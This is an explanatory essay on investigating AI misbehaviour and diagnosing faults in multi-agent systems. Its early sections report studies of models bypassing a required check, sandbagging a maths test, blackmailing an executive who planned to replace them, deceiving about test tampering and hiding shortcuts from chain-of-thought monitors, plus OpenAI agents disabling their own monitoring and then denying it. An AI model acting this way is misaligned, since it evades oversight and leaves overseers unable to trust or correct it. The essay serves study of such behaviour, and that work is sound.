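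*Model Incrimination* (2026) sets out a two-stage procedure. Investigators first read the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) to collect possible explanations. They then work out what each explanation predicts and test the predictions, mainly by changing the prompt or the environment. Since nobody knows the true motive, the paper relies on agreement among several independent experiments.

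The paper provides six practice environments, and in each one a model acting as an agent does something worrying. In one, Kimi K2 Thinking cuts a coding job short, and in another, DeepSeek R1 deliberately does badly on a maths test. The paper also concludes that frontier models reward hack strategically and weaker models do not. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task.

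*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases that had a harmless explanation on closer inspection. Four of them show how varied these cases are.

| Action | Worrying explanation | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 made up search results after testers inserted false claims about Anthropic | Deception | The model took the claims for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore |
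| Gemini 3 Pro broke a rule to use only one tool, after that tool stopped working properly | Deception | The behaviour stopped when the instructions covered a broken tool |
| DeepSeek R1 underperformed on a maths test | Avoiding the consequences of a high score | The model often read a document about those consequences as an instruction to do badly |
| Kimi K2 Thinking wrote the answers to test questions into a prompt it had to improve | Reward hacking | The behaviour stopped when the model had to note after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this |

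Some of these verdicts are less certain than others. The essay attributes Kimi's behaviour in the last row to poor judgement, but a model that knew it was cheating might also stop if it had to report on itself every turn. As with the shutdown instruction, the change could have helped the model see a mistake or kept it from acting on a misaligned motive.

### A shortcut with a plain motive

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes, in its most detailed example, how Kimi K2 Thinking handled a small programming job. The model had to add an automatic check for type errors (places where code uses the wrong kind of data) and then save its changes to the project. The project already contained many of these errors, and the new check blocked the save until somebody fixed them all. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check, which violated the prompt. In those runs, it often remarked in its reasoning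 on how much work it would take to fix the errors.

The investigators first tested whether the shortcut was deliberate. If the model was avoiding work, it should take the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors to fix, and the rate did fall smoothly as they removed errors. If it had misunderstood the job, it should sometimes have advised against fixing the errors when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did.

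The second test is limited because a model may judge a run differently from outside than it would in the middle of the job. In a related study, Aditya Singh, Gerson Kroiz and colleagues gave Kimi a task in which it sometimes cheated by reading a file that held a secret number. Kimi called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked in a continuation of the same run, but never when shown the run from outside. Kimi's advice about the type errors is therefore only indirect evidence of how it understood the instructions, and the smooth response to the number of errors is better evidence.

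The investigators then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would object to the shortcut. They let the model choose between a narrow review of its work, which would miss the shortcut, and a broad one, which would reveal it. A model trying to hide the shortcut should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking it than after fixing everything, but Kimi did not.

The essay concludes that Kimi's laziness was real and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment. It also warns that Kimi may have suspected a test, found the choice confusing or been unwilling to cover anything up. These possibilities make the result weaker evidence against misalignment. Suppose an investigator starts with a 20% probability that Kimi was misaligned. If a misaligned model would have shown its misalignment in half of such experiments, finding nothing lowers the probability to 11%. If it would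 have done so in only one in ten, the probability falls only to 18%.

### Removing one line about goals

Anthropic ran the best-known blackmail experiments. According to Fortune, the company let 16 models send emails and read sensitive data on their own, and some models from several developers resorted to blackmail. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use. In one version of the experiment, most models blackmailed an executive who planned to replace them, even though the prompt gave them no particular goal and the replacement had the same priorities. That looks more like self-preservation than the shutdown results do.

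*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that Hopman and colleagues removed one instruction from the prompt. The instruction was to analyse the model's situation and what this meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without it, Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%.

The line directed the model's attention to a threat. It wasn't ambiguous, and it didn't tell the model to blackmail anybody. The drop of 68 percentage points shows that the line had a large effect, but it could have either created a concern about survival or brought out one the model already had. The remaining 18% needs another explanation either way. The essay also cites Macar and colleagues, who found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on how often it blackmailed. This points to other causes, even in runs where the model openly discusses survival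 in its reasoning.

### Did o3 do badly on purpose?

In the experiment behind the longest dispute, a model taking a maths test finds a document stating that if it gets more than half of the arithmetic questions right, the developers will not deploy it and will train it to forget its arithmetic. Both DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately underperform in this situation, which is called sandbagging.

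Singh, Kroiz and their colleagues suspected that the models took the document as a hint to do badly. They tested two changes, neither of which told the model to do its best. The first removed a sentence about deployment from the prompt, added neutral details to the document and marked the consequences as a note for developers. The second replaced the consequences with a log entry recording that the policy still applied but that models should not see it during tests. Each change eliminated the sandbagging in both models. The team designed the changes for R1 and tried them on o3 only afterwards, so they had not tuned the wording to o3.

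A researcher who worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which had reported sandbagging by o3, objected that confusion could not explain all the evidence. In the paper's experiments, o3 did not sandbag when a high score would have led to some other bad consequence, such as developers losing their jobs. If o3 read any warning about high scores as a request for low ones, it should have sandbagged in those cases too.

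Singh's side replied that the prompt opened by saying the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. They argued that only a consequence about deployment would conflict with that opening and confuse the model. The critic then reported results for prompts without the opening, with 200 samples per condition. Unrelated consequences still caused no significant sandbagging, but many of the prompts still led to it when the consequence was unlearning or a refusal to deploy.

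The forensics team accepted that these results met its objection and withdrew its claim that ambiguity fully explained o3's behaviour. It still considered its two changes evidence of confusion. The critic considered them worthless as evidence, because an investigator can nearly always find some edit that makes a behaviour disappear. The critic claimed only that some of o3's sandbagging came from wanting to avoid the consequences.

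Comparing different consequences gives stronger evidence about o3 than the forensics team's two edits do, because it changes what is at stake but keeps the structure of the warning. The edits made the document less confusing, but they also made the consequences less prominent, so they could have weakened a motive as well as reduced a misunderstanding. Both causes may well have contributed. If the investigation had stopped after the edits, it would have ruled out misalignment in o3 too early.

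### Practising on cases with a known answer

Neither side can check its conclusion about why o3 underperformed, because there is no confirmed answer to compare it with. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested investigators on models for which the answer was known. One team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the underperforming models using their behaviour, their internal activity or further training.

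*If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests a similar test with two models that take the same bad action for different reasons. In its example, both models have to pay back a friend, and both send the money to an address that is wrong by one letter. The guilty model had a secret instruction to use that address. The innocent model did the job honestly, and the investigators then changed the address wherever it appeared in the record of the run. A good forensic report would convince an independent judge that only the first model was guilty.

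Provenance would help here, because the friend's correct address appears in the guilty model's records but not in the innocent model's. But it would not distinguish the guilty model from one that had miscopied the address. To tell those two apart, an investigator would have to find out what the model was trying to do, for example by rerunning the payment to see whether the same letter changes every time.

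### How far the written reasoning can be trusted

Model forensics starts with the chain of thought because it suggests explanations that nobody would otherwise consider. Few people would have guessed that Claude invented search results because it thought it was under attack. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* adds that a monitor that could answer any yes-or-no question about a model would not replace readable reasoning, because the investigator would still have to know what to ask.

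The reasoning is less reliable as evidence of which explanation is right. Singh and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. A legal review in the company's files revealed that its main client used the product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs, but never did so when the files contained an ordinary legal review instead.

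The model gave several reasons at once, including the law, ethics and the interests of investors. The team removed the material behind each reason in turn. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate of warnings from 65% to 35%. This was about three times the effect of any other single change, although ethics was not the reason the model cited most often. The rate fell to about 3% only when the team removed several factors together.

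Changing the recipient revealed something else.

| Recipient of the email | Runs with a warning |
|---|---|
| Company's board | 88% |
| Investors | 65% |
| Possible buyer of the company | 56% |
| Reporter | 29% |
| Regulator | 23% |
| Landlord | 11% |

A model concerned only with human rights should have been at least as willing to warn a regulator as an investor. The pattern suggests that the model was also protecting people with money at stake. Someone reading a single run could not have seen this, because each run has only one recipient.

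In another of the team's experiments, the reasoning did help to cause the action. DeepSeek R1 discovered that someone had tampered with a test and then had to report on it. It deceived the reader in 46.9% of runs when the culprit was an earlier copy of itself, and in 7.4% when the culprit was a developer. Removing sentences about being the same model from its reasoning lowered the 46.9% to 33%, so the stated reason explains only part of the deception.

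Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

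If signs of cheating fairly measure how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2), while openly described ones fell by only about 10%. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

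Even without such a penalty, some models can control what they write there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model on CoTControl, a benchmark that did not exist when Google released the model. Models can also leave more of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

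### Turning internal activity into text

Lindsey points to a different kind of record, the model's activations. These are the long lists of numbers a language model uses to compute its answer, and they exist whether or not the model writes anything down. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, has shifted from trying to explain them completely to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. Lindsey says that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and that translating activations into text is proving practical. Anthropic already bases monitors of its live systems on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

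One of these tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two models train together, so the first learns to include the information the second needs. The training doesn't require examples of correct descriptions, which nobody could write without already knowing what the activations mean.

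A monitor could use this method to check one doubt about the Kimi experiment, that the model may have suspected a test without saying so. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that when Anthropic applied the method to a coding benchmark, the decoded text described the situation as an evaluation in 26% of problems. If such descriptions appeared just before the model chose an honest-looking option, an investigator would give that choice less weight.

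However, Dubach notes that the descriptions can contain false statements and that they vary with the network layer the activation comes from. Training rewards a description for allowing a good reconstruction, which it might still do with one false detail. A theme that recurs across many layers and runs deserves more trust than a single striking sentence, but it still needs an independent test. Dubach also worries about developers rewarding models for harmless-looking activations, which could make this record less reliable, as Google's accidental penalty did to the written one.

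Computing a model's activations also requires its weights, so a company that rents a model from a developer would have to ask the developer to investigate.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. As ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026), the company said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents had pushed too hard to complete their work. It also said it had no satisfying explanation.

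The possible causes are the same as in the shutdown experiments, but they predict different things in further tests.

| Explanation | What reruns should show |
|---|---|
| The instruction was unclear | The behaviour stops when the instruction excludes the monitoring, and the agent openly reports what it did |
| The agent pushes too hard to finish | The behaviour occurs mainly when monitoring slows or blocks the task |
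| The agent aims to avoid oversight | The behaviour also occurs when monitoring does not affect the task, and the agent hides it more often when discovery would have consequences |

The false denial is especially important because it could be a sign of concealment, which the investigators of Kimi's shortcut looked for and did not find. An unclear instruction could explain why an agent changed the monitoring, but not why it later denied doing so. Still, a single denial does not prove that the agent meant to deceive. It may have lost track of an earlier step or failed to recognise that its action weakened anything. Showing the agent the record of that step and asking again would test both possibilities, and repeating the question across many reruns would show whether the denial was a rare slip.

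These tests need a faithful copy of the original situation and an agent that does not recognise the copy as a test. OpenAI still had no satisfactory explanation, even though it can read its agents' full reasoning and rerun its own models as often as it likes. A runtime monitor that sees only one run, and less of it, can report that an agent has interfered with the monitoring, which is reason enough to stop the agent, but it should not judge the motive.

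## Can a monitor tell a fault between components from a fault inside one?

In case C of the misdirected payment, a stranger gets Alice's money because the two tools number people differently. Nobody's motive is in question, and the assistant and both tools meet their own specifications, so a monitor that checks each one separately finds no fault.

The evidence for a composition error like this is in what passed between components and how each one interpreted it. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so checking every component can't replace checking the whole system.

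*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) gives an example from a system that combines probability estimates from several language models. Claude put the probability of one claim at 84%, and Llama put the probability of its opposite at 89%. Either number is acceptable alone, but the two should add up to 100% and instead add up to 173%. A monitor needs both numbers and this rule to detect the inconsistency, which shows only that at least one estimate is wrong.

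Whether a fault lies between two components or inside one also depends on their specifications. If the payment tool's documentation says that it accepts the contact tool's numbers, the fault is inside the payment tool. If neither tool's documentation mentions the other, the fault lies between them. The trace is the same in both cases, so the monitor needs the specifications too.

### Recording what crosses a boundary

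*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tracing tool that logs the sending and receipt of each message between agents as separate events. Each event records the sender, the receiver, the channel, a message identifier, a short preview and a fingerprint (a hash) of the content. If the sent and received fingerprints differ, the message changed in transit.

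The tool can also inject faults at the same points, for instance by delaying, dropping or truncating a message. In a test on ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, delaying one message by one second lengthened the run by 59 seconds on average. The median was 6.6 seconds, so a few runs account for much of the average. Some of the extra time may be ordinary variation, because the same task can run differently each time.

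Matching fingerprints show that both sides had the same text. That is not enough to identify the fault in case C, where the number 4417 reaches the payment tool unaltered but with a different meaning.

Provenance has a similar limit. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) tested three systems built from several safeguards, and each one still failed a whole family of boundary tests, in all ten variants:

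- A business system correctly used an official record that was itself wrong.
- A system for checking files compared an altered file with a list that somebody had already changed to match it.
- A map system accepted a readable image that came from the wrong source.

The paper concludes that provenance shows where a value came from, but not whether the source picked the intended object, and that more retries would not supply the missing evidence. In the payment example, a log could correctly trace 4417 to the contact tool without revealing the mismatch.

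### How many failures arise between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) provides the most widely used count of failures in multi-agent systems. Its taxonomy, MAST, sorts failures into 14 types, and the current version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. About 44% of the failures fall under system design, 32% under misalignment between agents (poor coordination, not the misaligned motives of the previous section) and 24% under checking the finished work.

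Design and coordination therefore account for about three-quarters of the total, but not all of these are composition errors. One design type, an agent disobeying its assigned role, could be a plain model error. A language model also labelled the full set of traces, and Cemri and colleagues point out that similar-looking behaviour can have different root causes.

One trace shows how MAST's labels can miss a fault between components. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent wrote an example of what a test might output, with a caveat that nobody had run it. The caveat disappeared when the example was merged with a real observation for a handover. The next stage accepted the combined report as a test result, and the run ended. MAST labels this as disobeying a role and withholding information, both of which describe an agent's conduct. The paper instead proposes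 a fix at the handover, where the software should accept the claim "tested" only if it comes with a record of the test being run.

Wang and colleagues observe that failures in planning and dividing up the work often cannot be attributed to one faulty agent. A diagnoser required to name a single agent will name one even in these cases.

### What would settle the question

A label such as "coordination failure" doesn't specify which record would justify it. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) asks what evidence is enough to conclude that a system broke one of its own rules for passing on, accepting, storing or acting on shared information. Han calls these rules collective mechanisms.

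The paper's main example is a team of agents that has to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports support BETA, with a weight of two each. Two others support DELTA, with a weight of three each, but both are copies of one news story, and the rule is to count copies once. BETA should win four to three. In one run, the step that admits evidence counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead six to four. The system still answered BETA, because the agent combining the reports had the same rule in its instructions and removed the duplicate. The final answer and the public messages looked normal, and the error was visible only in the admission step's internal log.

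Han's method is to write a diagnostic contract for each mechanism. It has two parts:

- a violation predicate, which defines what counts as breaking the rule
- an evidence specification, which lists the records that can settle whether that happened, the facts about the task that matter, and the conditions under which a log counts as complete

To apply the contract, let *W(E)* be all the runs that could have produced exactly the records *E*. The verdict is

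$$d(E)=\begin{cases}\text{supported} & \text{if every run in } W(E) \text{ breaks the rule,}\\ \text{ruled out} & \text{if no run in } W(E) \text{ breaks the rule,}\\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

"Unknown" therefore means that the records fit both a run that broke the rule and a run that kept it. If the records contradict each other, the contract returns no verdict and reports that the measurement is invalid.

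For case C, an engineer could write a contract requiring a payee number to refer to the same person in both tools.

| Records available | Verdict on whether the rule was broken |
|---|---|
| Names of the tools called | Unknown |
| The number returned and the number paid, both 4417 | Unknown |
| The same, plus the full name each tool holds for 4417, and the names differ | Supported |
| The same, and both tools identify the same person | Ruled out |

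The last row shows what an investigator would find in case U, where 4417 refers to the other Alice in both tools. That rules out a mismatch between the tools, so the investigator would go back to the request.

### Why missing records cannot reverse a verdict

Operators often delete parts of a log. Han proves that this can change a verdict from "supported" or "ruled out" to "unknown", but never from "supported" to "ruled out" or the reverse.

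This is because more runs fit a log with fewer records. Suppose every run that fits the full log broke the rule. Those runs all fit the shortened log too, so the verdict cannot become "ruled out". If some runs that kept the rule now fit as well, the verdict becomes "unknown". The same argument applies when every run that fits the full log kept the rule.

This holds only if nobody treats a missing record as proof that something didn't happen. Suppose a complete log of the messages an agent received includes a report it needed, so the contract rules out a delivery failure. If somebody deletes that entry but still describes the log as complete, the report seems not to have arrived, and the verdict on a delivery failure changes to "supported". Under Han's rule, anyone who deletes an entry must also withdraw the claim that the log is complete.

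It also follows that if a few records are enough to determine the verdict, deleting any of the others cannot change it. Han presents both results as tests for diagnosers, not as new theory. A monitor that violates either one produces a diagnosis that its evidence does not support.

### Four places where a team of agents can break its rules

Han wrote contracts for four mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What counts as a violation | Record that can settle it | Similar case that is not a violation |
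|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Information that an agent needs does not reach it | The input the agent actually received | The missing information had no bearing on the decision |
| Admission of evidence | The system accepts or weights a report against the rules | The admission decision and the origin of each report | The system correctly rejects a suspicious report |
| Shared state | The system loses or overwrites an accepted item, or leaves it out of date | The shared state before and after the update | The change affects something the task does not use |
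| Action | The system does not carry out a correct decision as a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt | The decision itself was wrong |

These contracts don't cover an agent's own reasoning errors unless the errors also break one of the rules, so they can partly separate faults between agents from faults inside them. A supported violation shows that a shared mechanism failed, but not that the failure caused the bad outcome. If the contracts rule out all four violations, a reasoning error becomes more likely, but a mechanism without a contract could still be responsible.

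To test the contracts, Han needed runs in which it was certain whether a mechanism had failed. Han saved each run up to the step where the mechanism acts, then continued it in three ways: unchanged, with that mechanism broken, and with it restored. If Han had rerun the whole system with a broken mechanism, the models might have written different reports, which could also have changed the outcome.

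Each team had three agents that supplied reports, one that combined them and one that submitted the decision. The two main tasks were weighing reports, as in the BETA example, and identifying one of 24 objects from reports about its colour, shape and mark. Each of the 72 test problems ran on four agent frameworks (AutoGen, LangGraph, CAMEL and MetaGPT), which gave 288 sets of three continuations.

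| Broken mechanism | Runs with a confirmed violation | Runs in which the answer was still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 72 | 0 |
| Admission of evidence | 72 | 43 |
| Shared state | 72 | 0 |
| Action | 72 | 0 |

The zeros follow from the design, since breaking any of those three mechanisms left the system no way to reach the right answer. The admission result is more informative, because a monitor that investigates only failed runs would have missed 43 of the 72 violations (60%).

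The true share was probably higher, because 24 of the 29 failed runs had reached a limit of 1,000 tokens without giving an answer. With a much larger limit, 58 of the 72 runs ended with the right answer. In a separate task, where the team had to assign work to agents with limited capacity, 28 of 137 runs with a broken mechanism still found the best possible assignment.

Han does not estimate how often this happens in real use. But when a team's admission step fails this way, the team depends entirely on a later agent noticing the duplicate. An engineer who shortens that agent's instructions could expose a fault that has been there for months.

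### What a model concludes from the records

Han then asked a language model to find the broken mechanism. The prompt defined the four mechanisms but not what counted as sufficient evidence. The model identified 76 of the 288 broken mechanisms (26.4%) when it could read only the agents' public messages and the final action, and 182 (63.2%) when it could also read the frameworks' internal records.

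The public outputs revealed almost nothing except failed actions, which are easy to notice because the system rejects them. Case C has no such rejection, because the payment tool accepts 4417. The internal records made every routing failure identifiable, but the model still missed most of the admission and shared-state violations.

The next experiment gave the model only selected records. Han prepared four versions of each of 384 cases: one with all the relevant records, one without some irrelevant records, and two without decisive records. With all the relevant records, the model identified all 192 violations and raised no false alarms in the other 192 cases. This suggests that much of the earlier difficulty was in finding the right records in a long log.

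When the decisive records were missing, the right answer was "unknown", but the model gave a definite verdict in 576 of 768 cases. Two other prompts stated the contracts and explained the three verdicts, and one of them added five worked examples.

| Prompt | Completed outputs | Claimed to know when the answer was unknown | Reversed a verdict after a deletion | Kept its verdict after an irrelevant deletion |
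|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1,536 of 1,536 | 576 of 768 (75%) | 138 of 1,152 | 259 of 384 |
| With the contracts | 1,199 of 1,536 | 53 of 533 (10%) | 0 of 748 | 287 of 287 |
| With the contracts and examples | 1,031 of 1,536 | 8 of 435 (2%) | 0 of 561 | 227 of 228 |

Among the outputs that the model completed, stating the contracts largely prevented unsupported claims. But the prompts with contracts also had much lower token limits than the generic one, so many of their outputs were unusable. The comparison is therefore inconclusive under the criteria that Han set in advance.

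Even if the model had wrongly claimed to know in every case with a missing output, the rate would be 38% (288 of 768) for the prompt with contracts and 44% for the prompt with examples, both well below 75%. The improvement in this benchmark is therefore probably real, although its size is uncertain and every diagnoser used the same family of models.

### Systems that somebody else built

In the main benchmark, Han wrote both the rules and the software that enforced them. To test whether the contracts work elsewhere, Han looked for mechanisms in independently developed systems and accepted only those where the system's own code already enforced the rule and recorded the necessary evidence.

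Four mechanisms qualified: two in MetaGPT, one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, and one in Co-STORM, a system in which several agents research a topic together. Other candidates did not, such as an approval gate in the Agents SDK that authorizes actions but doesn't determine which evidence to accept. The contracts identified all 37 broken runs and raised no false alarms on the unchanged or restored ones.

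Existing collections of traces rarely contain the records the contracts need. Han applied the contracts to 156 of the full multi-agent traces in TraceElephant and could not confirm any violations. In 147 traces every verdict was unknown, and in the other nine the contracts only ruled out a narrow kind of routing failure. A trace can include everything the models read and wrote but still omit what the software between them did.

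On Co-STORM, the prompt with contracts still led the model to answer "unknown" in all 28 test cases when the decisive record was missing. But when only irrelevant records were missing, the model kept its verdict in 13 of 28 cases, compared with 287 of 287 in the benchmark. The sample is small, the tasks differ, and the reviewing models had found the match between contract and mechanism ambiguous. Still, an operator who has tested a diagnostic prompt on a benchmark should test it again on the system it will monitor.

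### When the monitor cannot check the real rule

Researchers who study rules for groups of software agents, which they call norms, met the same problem long before language models. In 2013, Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout analysed monitors that cannot tell some runs apart, and asked how to combine several of them into one that detects every violation. In *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (2014), Alechina, Dastani and Logan changed the norm instead of the monitor.

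Their example is a road with a 60 mph limit, on which cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The only camera detects just whether a car is going faster than 70. Their monitor has three possible answers, like Han's contracts. It reports a violation for a car at 80. The camera gives the same reading for cars at 60 and 70, so the answer for both is undefined, and the monitor can never confirm that a driver obeyed the limit.

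A better camera would reduce the number of undefined cases. If that is too expensive, the authority can enforce a weaker norm that the camera can check perfectly, in this case a limit of 70. Alechina and colleagues show how to calculate the best such norm, meaning the one that misses the fewest violations without punishing any driver who obeyed the original limit. The calculation can take exponential time.

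The method would also suit a payment service that reveals only the first letter of an account holder's name. The monitor cannot check that the account belongs to Alice, but it can require the letter A. If the names in the two systems are reliable, this rule never blocks a correct payment. It would stop a payment to Bob but not one to Andrew. The log should therefore name the rule that the monitor checked, or an investigator may later assume that the monitor confirmed Alice's identity.

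Norm monitoring assumes a known model of the system, whereas Han's contracts refer to particular records in real software. This makes the contracts easier to apply to agents, but someone has to read each system's source code to find out which records can be trusted.

### Boundaries with a different owner on each side

A monitor can compare the two sides of a boundary only if it has records from both, and the sides may belong to different organizations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for a different person or company and kept its own files private. It found that the protocols do not reconcile two agents' beliefs or the records they file. A fact can appear in the agents' conversation and be missing from both sides' records.

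No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Such checks happened only when the software enforced them, for instance by automatically comparing two results and rejecting them if they differed.

In one run, an agent working on an antitrust case reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although another agent had it and nobody had asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues note that an outside observer cannot tell such a mistake from deliberate deception without logs of what each agent did in its own environment. When the agents belong to different companies, neither company is likely to share its logs, so a monitor that works for only one side will often have to abstain from naming a cause.

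As in Han's experiments, agents could behave badly and still reach a good outcome. In a dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the result, but the supplier's agent had disclosed confidential information while reaching it. The study relied on automated tagging for much of its classification, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they do.

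### Rules that nobody wrote down

Han broke one mechanism at a time, but real systems can have several faults at once, which can hide each other. If the contact tool returned the wrong number and the payment tool happened to use that number for Alice, she would still be paid. Separate contracts for the two rules could in principle find both faults, but Han did not test this.

A more basic limit is that a contract can check only the rules somebody has written down. Case C probably exists because nobody wrote the rule. The developers of the contact tool and the payment tool each assumed that a payee number had only one meaning. Consistency-based diagnosis has the same weakness, since it can identify the numbering as the fault only if the engineer has listed it as a component.

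A broader rule can cover mistakes the engineer did not foresee. The rule "The money must reach the person named by the contact tool" does not mention numbering, but a monitor that can read the account holder's name would detect that case C breaks it. The violation alone would not show whether the model miscopied the number or the tools disagree about what it means. Comparing the number the contact tool returned with the number the model sent would show which happened.

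## What is the smallest set of logs that separates the causes?

Telling each pair of causes apart has required its own evidence, such as how many contacts matched a name or who holds an account in the payment tool. An operator could record all of this for every run, but storage costs money and much of the evidence is private. Control engineers face the same problem, which they call sensor selection, when they decide which sensors to install in a machine. Given a list of events that sensors could detect and the cost of detecting each, they look for the cheapest set that keeps every fault diagnosable.

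### Why the cheapest set is hard to find

An engineer can quickly check one proposed set by treating every event outside it as unobservable and running the twin-plant test. The difficulty is the number of sets, since thirty candidate events have more than a billion subsets. *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems* (Yoo and Lafortune, 2002) proved that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every system.

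An engineer can often find a good set by starting with all the sensors and trying to remove them one at a time, beginning with the most expensive. If the system stays diagnosable without a sensor, the engineer leaves it out. This works because adding a sensor never makes a diagnosable system undiagnosable. At the end, removing any remaining sensor would make the system undiagnosable, but a different set may still be cheaper.

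Fan's *The Minimal Cost Algorithm for off-line Diagnosability of Discrete Event Systems* gives an example with five events that cost 13, 9, 7, 5 and 2. The system is diagnosable with the events costing 9 and 2, or with those costing 7, 5 and 2. The shortcut drops the event costing 13, then the one costing 9, because the other three are still enough. It ends with a total cost of 14, while the cheapest set, 9 and 2, costs 11.

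Fan's own method uses the shortcut's total as an upper limit and tests only sets with lower totals. It can also begin by finding the events that every sufficient set must include. An event is required if removing it alone from the full list makes the system undiagnosable. In the example, only the event costing 2 is required.

### Causes against records

For a single task, an operator can do a small version of this by hand. *Optimal test / sensor selection problems formalized as integer programs* describes isolating faults by the pattern of tests that pass and fail. The misdirected payment allows the same approach. Suppose the operator knows that the money went to the wrong person and can record the answers to four yes-or-no questions, where 1 means yes:

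- Document text: does the invoice contain an order to pay 4417?
- Source of the account number: did 4417 come from the invoice?
- Matching contacts: did the address book return more than one Alice?
- Identifier binding: does 4417 mean different people in the two tools?

The numbers in the last row are invented, but they reflect that a whole document takes more space and contains more private data than a single flag.

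| Cause | Document text | Source of the account number | Matching contacts | Identifier binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U (underspecification) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| I (injected input) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C (composition error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M (model error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (delegated detail) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

A set of records separates two causes if their rows differ in at least one chosen column. Let *a<sub>ir</sub>* be the entry for cause *i* and record *r*, let *c<sub>r</sub>* be the record's cost, and let *x<sub>r</sub>* be 1 if the operator keeps that record and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

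$$\min\sum_r c_r x_r\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{r:\,a_{ir}\neq a_{jr}}x_r\ge 1\ \text{ for every pair of causes } i,j.$$

The first causes to separate are U, I, C and M. M has a 0 in every column, so each of the other three needs a record in which it has a 1. Matching contacts is the only such record for U, and identifier binding is the only one for C. For I, the operator can use either the document text (10) or the source of the number (2). The set with the lowest total therefore has three records, and its total is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6.

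Two yes-or-no records have four possible combinations, so in principle they could distinguish four causes. No two columns in this table do that, but software could compute two flags that do from three of the columns. Flag A would be on if more than one contact matched or the numbering differed. Flag B would be on if the number came from the invoice or the numbering differed. U would then turn on only A, I only B, C both, and M neither. Storing two flags instead of three records saves a little space, but the software still has to check all three facts.

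All four records become necessary if we add case D, in which the user told the assistant to use an outdated number on a genuine invoice. D differs from M only in the source of the number, and from I only in the document text. The total rises from 6 to 16.

Logging the document adds 10 to the total and separates only one more pair of causes, because the other three records already separate all the rest. Whether to log it depends on how often invoices carry planted instructions and how much it matters to tell these two causes apart. Without the document, the operator can't tell whether to look for a fraudster or ask Alice for her new number. A record of what the user authorized could separate the same pair and add less than 10, because the user allowed the invoice to supply the number only in D.

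### Events that a log shows but does not tell apart

A log can also show that something happened without showing exactly what. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) models this with a mask, which gives each event a label or deletes it. Suppose a mask labels both *a* and *d* as 1, labels *c* as 2, and deletes *b*. The sequence *a*, *b*, *c*, *b*, *d* becomes 1, 2, 1. From each 1, the monitor can infer that *a* or *d* happened, but not which one. If the mask deleted both, the log would not show that either had happened.

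Redacting a log often means masking its values. If an operator replaces every payee's number with the word "number", a monitor can detect that the assistant supplied a number but can't compare it with anything.

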